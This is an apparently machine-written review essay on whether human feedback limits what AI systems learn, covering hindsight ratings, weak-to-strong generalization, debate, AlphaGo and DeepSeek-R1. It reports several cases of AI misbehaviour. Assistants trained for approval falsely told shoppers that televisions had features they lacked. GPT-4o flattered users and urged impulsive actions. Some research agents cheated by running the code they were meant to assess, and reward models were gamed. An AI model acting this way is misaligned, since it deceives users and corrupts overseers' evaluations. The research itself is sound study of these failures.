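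The critique leaves much of the original study intact. Nobody has repeated the study with human evaluators, and the original evaluators did have the passage in front of them, even if three minutes was too little time to read it. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. But the size of the original effect now looks like an unreliable guide to ordinary RLHF. The rerun also counts somewhat in the raters' favour, because a reward learned from general human preferences pushed the policy towards correct answers once the relevant evidence was available.

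### The same advice, judged before and after

Silver and Sutton object mainly to the timing of the judgement, which neither of those experiments varied. Liang and colleagues varied it in the experiments that accompany their distinction between foresight and hindsight value. Most of these experiments were set in a simulated shop.

A customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has three televisions. The assistant can see a table listing each one's price and eight features. The customer cannot see the table and has to ask. The customer then buys one of the three or leaves with nothing, and the researchers calculate the true utility of the result:

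- If the customer buys nothing, the utility is 0.
- If the purchase lacks the required feature, the utility is −1.
- If it has the feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable set was available for $1,000 scores 0.8.

Two further settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, follow the same pattern.

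Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the customer and gave the training feedback. In one condition it compared two conversations as soon as the customer had decided what to do, before knowing the outcome. In the other it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. Each setting used 10,000 training comparisons. The table gives the shop results for a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

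| Training method | When the feedback came | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The first assistant's customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The lowest possible score for a purchase is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they had asked for. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight said that none did. Training a Llama-3-8B assistant on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility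 in the restaurant and course settings.

The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. Reinforcement learning still reached a utility of 0.12 when the assistant's own small model replaced the 70-billion-parameter one as the simulator.

The researchers then tested two assistants on 200 people, with half using each one. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with direct preference optimization. After deciding what to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

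| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two assistants apart before they saw the outcome. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with how well they later did. This is the section's most direct evidence that early ratings can fail to reflect consequences.

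In the study, though, people only tested the finished assistants, and a language model gave all the feedback used to train them. Real shoppers might have given different feedback, although the nearly equal first ratings suggest that they would have missed the same false claims. More importantly, waiting both delayed the judgement and gave the rater a fact that had been available to the assistant all along. A rater with the product table could have caught the false claim before anybody bought anything. But nobody could know the effect of the later bedtime until the man had tried it.

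The best available policy in the shop was to describe the televisions truthfully and recommend the cheapest suitable one, which any shopkeeper could have suggested. The experiment therefore shows that training for approval can lead an agent away from a good strategy that people already know. The same is true of Wen and colleagues' tasks, where people had written the correct answers in advance. Evidence for Silver and Sutton's ceiling would require a strategy that works but that informed raters would still mark down.

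Liang and colleagues also calculate how long a rater would need to wait. Suppose that benefits arrive over many periods, each counting for γ times as much as the one before, and that the best and worst possible rewards in a period differ by R. If the rater sees the first N periods after the decision, the comparison of two policies can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 per month and R = 1, two policies can differ by at most 10 in total discounted reward. A rater who waits a year can be wrong by up to about 2.5, and one who waits three years by up to about 0.2. A day is plenty of time to judge a television. When a treatment's effects take ten years to show, waiting is much harder to fit into training, and the accuracy of any simulated outcome would matter more.

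### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and users found it absurdly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

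The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This diagnosis is tentative because OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and it has not published a test that separates their effects.

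Most of these ratings are prejudgements, even though they come from the person the advice is for. Someone who asks whether to confront their boss can rate the reply long before the confrontation. (A programmer who runs the suggested code before rating it is giving grounded feedback.) OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is closer to what Silver and Sutton recommend, though long-term satisfaction is still only a proxy for whether the advice helped.

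Other people's judgements could have prevented the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good, and so did a small user trial that tracked usage patterns as well as ratings. OpenAI released the model on the basis of these favourable results and later called that the wrong decision. The testers had not seen any consequences either, but they had spent longer with the model and knew what to look for. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against quick approval from users than against human judgement in general. OpenAI did not report what happened to people who followed the model's advice, so we can't compare the ratings with the advice's true value.

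### How a preference for agreement grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this sort of training increases agreement with false beliefs. They begin with the previous section's formula for the trained policy. Suppose that the man who wakes at four believes a glass of whisky at bedtime helps him sleep through. The starting model agrees with him with probability p and corrects him otherwise. Training changes the probability of agreement by

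p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of that formula's multiplier, e^(r/β), over the agreeing answers. m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one and β is 1, an assistant that agreed 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time after training. One that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%, because of the factor p(1 − p). Training therefore raises agreement only slightly when the starting model is already sure of the facts and rarely agrees with a mistaken user.

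When the pull towards the starting model is strong, only the average rewards matter. As it weakens, rare answers with very high scores start to dominate. Suppose that correcting answers always score 1, while agreeing answers usually score 0 but one in a hundred is so charming that it scores 8. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and training with a strong pull (β = 4) cuts their share from 20% to 17%. Training with a weaker pull (β = 1) raises it to 74%. A developer who tested the policy only after training with the strong pull would conclude that the reward discouraged flattery. Gao and colleagues' gold scores followed a similar pattern, improving under mild optimization and getting worse under more.

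This kind of optimization only amplifies a bias already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace that bias to comparisons in which raters prefer answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In their experiments, the reward often favoured agreement, and this caused behaviour to drift in every configuration. They propose a penalty on agreement, which they derive as the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Like Lang and colleagues' corrections, the penalty works only if developers already know what mistake the raters are making.

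Raters may not be the only source of sycophancy, however. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 openly available versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and others had gone through later stages of training. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly each model favoured its own answer, then how much that preference weakened when the prompt contained somebody's wrong suggestion. Counting only changed answers can mislead, because the same two-point drop in preference will overturn an answer favoured by one point but not an answer favoured by three.

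They found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Giving way when a user simply objects to an answer was largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training, including some that had only learned to copy example answers and had not yet trained on preferences. Shapira and colleagues show that preference training can still make sycophancy worse, but a developer who replaced every rater with a sensor would probably start from a model that already tends to agree with people.

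## Can people recognise strategies they could not have found?

In the language-model experiments, the errors were mostly raters approving bad answers, but the limit Silver and Sutton describe depends on raters marking down good ones. The main objection to their argument is that people can often judge a strategy they could never have found. If so, a rater limits the agent to strategies she can recognise as good, and these may go far beyond what she could do herself.

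### Checking a route and checking a sleep plan

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, built a research programme on this idea. They assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", and they support it with an analogy from computer science. With known methods, finding a round trip through a network of towns that visits each town exactly once can take exponentially long in the worst case, but checking a proposed route is quick, since it only means ticking off the towns. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Reward modelling relies on a similar difference, because the agent proposes behaviour and a person checks it.

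Leike and colleagues accept that judging an outcome isn't always easier than producing it. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is as hard as answering it, although they think judging becomes easier than answering if the agent also has to explain its answer. They also list outcomes that people can't evaluate unaided, such as machine code, a folded protein, or a new gene released into an ecosystem, where the effects come later.

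The analogy works best when the thing being judged contains all the evidence needed to judge it, as a proposed route does. It works less well for a sleep plan, because a doctor can't get all that evidence from reading the plan.

Leike and colleagues' assumption is also about outcomes. Judging an outcome gives grounded feedback, so the assumption counts against Silver and Sutton's broad claim, but it doesn't show that people are good at judging a proposal in advance. That requires a further assumption, which holds only in some fields.

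### A backflip in 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can "*recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". In their best-known example, they taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. The researchers themselves watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained against it, and the researchers kept judging clips of the robot's latest attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The researchers say it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for this task by hand.

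To measure how much the agent loses by learning from comparisons, the researchers also used eight standard robotics tasks and seven Atari games that have their own scores. The agent never saw the score. It learned either from people's comparisons of clips or from artificial comparisons that always favoured the higher-scoring clip. The researchers compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the score itself.

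| Task | Learning from artificial comparisons | Learning from people's comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robotics tasks | Nearly matched the true reward with 700 comparisons; slightly beat it with 1,400 | Usually slightly less effective than artificial ones, but clearly better on Ant, a four-legged robot |
| Beam Rider, Pong | Matched the game score or came close | On most games, similar to artificial comparisons or slightly worse |
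| Seaquest | Came close to the game score, but more slowly | As above |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot but never matched the game score | As above |
| Q*bert | Came close to the game score, but more slowly | Never got past the first level |
| Enduro | Learned poorly | Beat the same kind of learner trained on the game score |

Each result from human comparisons comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The two extreme results are more informative. Enduro is a driving game in which an agent that steers at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned to pass other cars. Judging an approach before it succeeds can therefore help with exploration. Q*bert was the other extreme, and the researchers suspect that its clips were too short and confusing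 to judge.

The backflip is a good counterexample to the broad claim, because nobody had to know how to move Hopper's joints. It is less useful against the narrow claim, because the raters were scoring a result. They already knew what a backflip looks like and could see from the clip whether the robot had done one.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. Their agents outperformed imitation alone in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, again without access to the game's score. However, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) report in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that this method did significantly worse than the demonstrator in many other cases.

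### Averaging out mistakes

A learner can also outperform its teachers if the teachers make different mistakes from one another. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed this with chess. They trained language models to predict the next move in games on the website Lichess between players rated below a cut-off. The models received no reward and no information about players' ratings.

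A model that perfectly copies the players it learned from can't beat the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues therefore lowered a setting called the *temperature*, which makes the model favour its most likely moves. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to taking a vote among those players.

Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six inferior moves, each 10% of the time. A model that copies the players faithfully plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays their most common move plays the best move every time. If instead half the players make the same tempting mistake and 40% find the best move, the second model makes that mistake every time.

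At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training data lacked variety, and they found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating cut-off rose. Most of the gain came from doing much better in a few positions, which fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues add that their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not come up with.

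*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two more ways for an imitator to outperform its sources. It can learn from each expert in that expert's speciality, or it can combine pieces of knowledge that no single expert put together. The framework leaves out what it calls "skill discovery", the ability that interests Silver and Sutton most.

The same reasoning applies to a panel of raters. If each doctor has her own unfounded dislikes, averaging the scores of many doctors will mostly cancel them out. If medical school taught them all to distrust later bedtimes, it won't. *Odds Law* (2026) derives how quickly shared mistakes use up the benefit of a larger panel. When the votes of n people have correlation γ, their vote share is only as stable as that of

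n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. This number can never exceed 1/γ. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand doctors are worth about ten independent ones. As the panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of meeting a case that misleads most doctors, and further recruits can't reduce it.

Language models that act as judges often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Replacing one human judge, such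 as a doctor, with a panel of the best AI judges may therefore add less independent judgement than the panel's size suggests.

### Extending a ranking

Brown and colleagues developed T-REX, a more ambitious method than averaging. It starts with a set of poor performances ranked from worst to best. A network learns to assign rewards to moments of play so that better performances get higher totals, again using the Bradley-Terry formula. A new agent then trains to maximise those rewards. Brown and colleagues hoped that whatever separates bad play from mediocre play would also separate good play from excellent play.

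T-REX was tested on eight Atari games, using 12 recorded performances of each by partly trained agents, with the on-screen score hidden. In seven games, the agent trained with T-REX beat the best recorded performance. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best recording had scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best had scored 84. It scored zero in Hero, where the best had scored 13,235.

In Q*bert, the best score in the recordings was 800, and the new agent reached 32,346. It repeatedly earned points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a strategy that none of the recordings showed. The agent appears to have discovered this strategy using a reward learned from rankings, though it may have been luck, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly in this game.

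In these tests, Brown and colleagues ranked the performances by their true scores, so T-REX learned from rankings without errors. They then paid people to compare videos of the same performances. Taking the most common answer for each pair and excluding ties, people ranked between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best recorded performance in five of the eight games, so extrapolating from rankings can work despite many scattered mistakes.

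A consistent mistake is more dangerous here than in a vote, because extrapolation extends it beyond the examples that were ranked. If the doctor always ranks earlier bedtimes above later ones, a method like T-REX could learn that earlier is better and recommend bedtimes earlier than any she has seen. Something similar happened in Pong, where the agent learned to prefer long games even though they did not lead to a significant win or loss.

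### Weak supervisors and strong students

Modern language models know a great deal before anyone rates them, so a rater may only need to indicate what she wants. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Their measure is the share of the gap that the weak supervision recovers:

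(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to zero with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On reward modelling, where students predicted which ChatGPT answers people preferred, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is the most relevant task to whether a rater's judgement limits what an AI can learn, because RLHF depends on it.

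Burns and colleagues think the method works because the larger model already represents the right answer and the labels only elicit it. With unlimited data, a student trained to match the labels would copy all its supervisor's errors and recover nothing. In practice, larger students copied fewer of the errors. Rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but no method worked in every setting.

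This explanation also implies a limit to the method. The larger models were trained on a huge amount of human writing, which included human-level answers to tasks like these. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. And if nobody has discovered a treatment, the model may have no knowledge of it for a rater's hints to draw out.

Later work mostly supports this account. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the effect mathematically as drawing out knowledge the strong model already has. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75% if the two know different things. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the method to interactive tasks such as online shopping, where training on a weak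 model's attempts, including its failures, recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. But *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong in exactly the cases its supervisor cannot see. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) cautions that reward models' gains on familiar comparisons may not carry over to different kinds of preference.

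In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

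So weak supervision of reward models can get past 10%, at least for small models. But when the researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be noise. The agents also had unlimited access to a server that scored their predictions against the true labels, and they used it constantly to find a method that works without a reliable judge. Someone supervising a model on questions that no one can answer would have no such server. Some agents also cheated, for example by running the code they were supposed to assess, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

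### Critics and debates

Developers can help the rater make fewer mistakes instead of relying on the strong model to overcome them. Leike and colleagues proposed doing this in stages, where agents trained on simpler tasks help people judge the next agent. To judge a novel, for instance, a person might have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar. The researchers left open whether small mistakes would accumulate from stage to stage.

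An AI *critic* points out flaws in an answer before the rater scores it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned four methods by hand, one of which trained the strong model to write critiques for its weak teacher. The best of the four recovered 23% of the gap on chat preferences, so the critic recovered no more than that. This was a small model helping an even smaller one, so the result may be weak evidence about people.

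In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer and is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. Help from a capable AI can therefore make a rater's judgement worse if nobody argues the other side.

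*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same contrast with people judging claims about COVID-19. Among judges who accepted mainstream science, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. Judges with sceptical views also improved after debates, from 62.0% to 69.0%. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell by almost 13 points when the single adviser argued against what they already believed.

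The newest experiment has less clear results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 3% of the time. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as a benefit that carries over, but its own statistical test does not support that. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings and got worse in some.

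*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce the reward itself. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. The paper also cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared ways of overseeing stronger systems in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger.

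Debate seems best suited to what Xing calls hidden differences, where the evidence is available but takes effort to notice. For the COVID-19 claims, scientists had already collected the evidence, and a debater only had to bring it to the judge's attention. However, if nobody has tried the later bedtime, two debaters can argue about how sleep works but neither can report its effect.

### How the experts learned

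A rater's judgement can also improve. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond what people knew. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. The study was small and provides no evidence from tournament games, but it suggests that people can learn at least some of what the program had discovered.

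A much larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, and used a superhuman program to judge their quality. Decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016. Some of the improvement may have come from copying, since moves copied from one strong program will score well with another. But the study also found that the programs' innovations prompted players to come up with new moves of their own.

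AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of one game against that champion, was one that "no human would have recommended", according to Leike and colleagues. Professionals came to trust such moves after the program had won with them. Likewise, the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas because it already had a record of beating everyone. If a panel of the same experts had scored each move when the program first tried it, their scores might well have trained it to stop making such moves.

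The ceiling can therefore rise, often after people see a result, although Silver and Sutton call it "impenetrable". Once a few patients have tried the later bedtime and slept better, the doctor can change her mind and score the next assistant accordingly. She could also change her mind without a trial if her objection rested on a misreading that a colleague or a good debater could correct. If other doctors didn't share her doubt, averaging their scores would have been enough. Neither discussion nor averaging helps with a treatment that every doctor distrusts for the same plausible reason and whose benefit appears only after someone has tried it.

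## What have agents found when a game, proof checker or program did the scoring?

A computer can usually finish a game of Go, check a proof or test a program within minutes, while a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. An agent working on Go, proofs or programs can try millions of ideas and get a score for each without anyone judging it in advance. If raters' mistakes hold agents back, agents without raters should find things in these fields that experts missed.

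### Go, with and without human games

AlphaGo played its famous move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The move was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though players usually make this move nearer the edge. It startled the professionals following the game, and some wondered at first if it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and took the match by four games to one.

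Silver and Sutton's argument depends on cases like this, where experts would probably have marked down a strategy that worked. But it is only one move, and AlphaGo might have won without it. AlphaGo had also learned a lot from people. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that one of AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. Learning from human games didn't stop AlphaGo from playing moves that surprised experts.

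The same team then built AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random weights, knew only the rules, and learned by repeating a cycle:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using its network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning.
2. It chooses a move that the simulations favoured. Some added randomness makes it try moves that the network would otherwise neglect.
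3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, who gets +1. The loser gets −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search favoured, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network keeps getting better examples to copy. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

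For comparison, Silver's team trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves in games from KGS, an online Go server, and it was right 60.4% of the time. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professionals' moves, but it beat the player trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations that were previously unknown.

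A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes, followed by AlphaGo Zero's self-play method | 4,858 |
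| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without its search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the more useful comparison for separating the effects of the reward and the starting point, because it started from human games but also learned from winning. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games, which might mean that starting from human play permanently limited Master. But Master also used features that people had designed by hand, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Master also beat the best professionals 60–0, so starting from human games can't have capped it at human level.

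None of these programs learned from a rater. The human-trained network copied experts' moves, so the experiment shows a limit on imitation and only suggests one on human judgement. Search also contributed to the results. As the last row of the table shows, AlphaGo Zero without search falls below every other program listed. The search works because the rules of Go give the exact result of every move, and no simulator is that accurate for a problem like a man waking at four.

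*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Silver and Sutton say AlphaZero found fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play. They also concede that agents of this kind never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended real-world problems.

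### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is more open-ended than Go, but a computer can still check a proof if somebody writes it in a formal language. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, trains on proofs in a formal language called Lean:

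1. A second language model translates about a million problems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean.
2. AlphaProof proposes a solution and searches through possible proof steps, trying either to prove the statement or to disprove it.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. Each verified proof reinforces AlphaProof's language model, which can then attempt harder problems.

Mistranslations in step 1 probably do little harm in training, because a garbled problem is still a mathematical statement and AlphaProof is rewarded only when Lean verifies a proof or disproof of it. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with around 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more.

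At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's three included the year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. However, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest by generating and proving variations of the problems until it could solve the originals.

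This is good evidence that an agent can learn a great deal from a proof checker, but weaker evidence that human raters would have limited what it learned. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped mark the solutions, called one construction non-obvious and "very impressive", so at least one expert could recognise its merit on reading it. However, no panel of mathematicians could have marked a hundred million proofs without getting tired or letting errors through.

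A more recent result suggests that a model can also learn to write proofs without formal checking. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that its M3 model passed the human gold-medal threshold on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. MiniMax trained the model with a *generative verifier*, a language model that judges proofs, and added an evolutionary search while the model solved problems. This verifier is an AI judge by the timing test, but a proof contains all the evidence needed to judge it.

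### How DeepSeek rewarded right answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simpler reward, which checks only the final answer. The developers first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a model that had learned to predict text, without the usual stage of copying worked examples. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. R1-Zero got one reward for a correct answer to a mathematics problem or for code that passed its tests, and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

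For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. The training method compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, leaving aside the format reward. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

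On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches without being taught to. Guo, Yang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of this work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025.

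DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that the models being trained learn to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes substantial resources. This decision supports Silver and Sutton's preference for checkable rewards, but DeepSeek made it because of errors in the reward model, which Gao and colleagues measured, rather than mistakes by human raters.

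R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. To make the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore brought human preferences back in. They started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and later combined several rewards:

| Kind of task | Source of reward |
|---|---|
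| Mathematics, code and logic | Automatic checks of the answer |
| General requests | A reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers |
| Safety | A reward model trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe |
| All of these | The share of the reasoning written in the right language |

DeepSeek's final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400, because the developers found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The preferences came from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than directly from people. That model compared each pair of answers four times, and the developers averaged its judgements. The language reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the results easier to read.

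Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, makes a similar distinction in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. She considers people's reading preferences an imperfect target for this kind of training because they are subjective.

### Does a reward for right answers teach anything new?

A model whose score rises from 15.6% to 77.9% has clearly improved, but it may have become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

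The results can differ greatly between small and large k. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other, so pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model has a more than 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model solves only one of them.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from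 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The starting models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions.

These researchers had removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it didn't cause the narrowing. When they restored a small penalty, pass@128 got much worse. Making 32 attempts per problem during training, instead of eight, helped slightly. Training the small models to copy long solutions from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve, so they could learn more than reinforcement learning had taught them.

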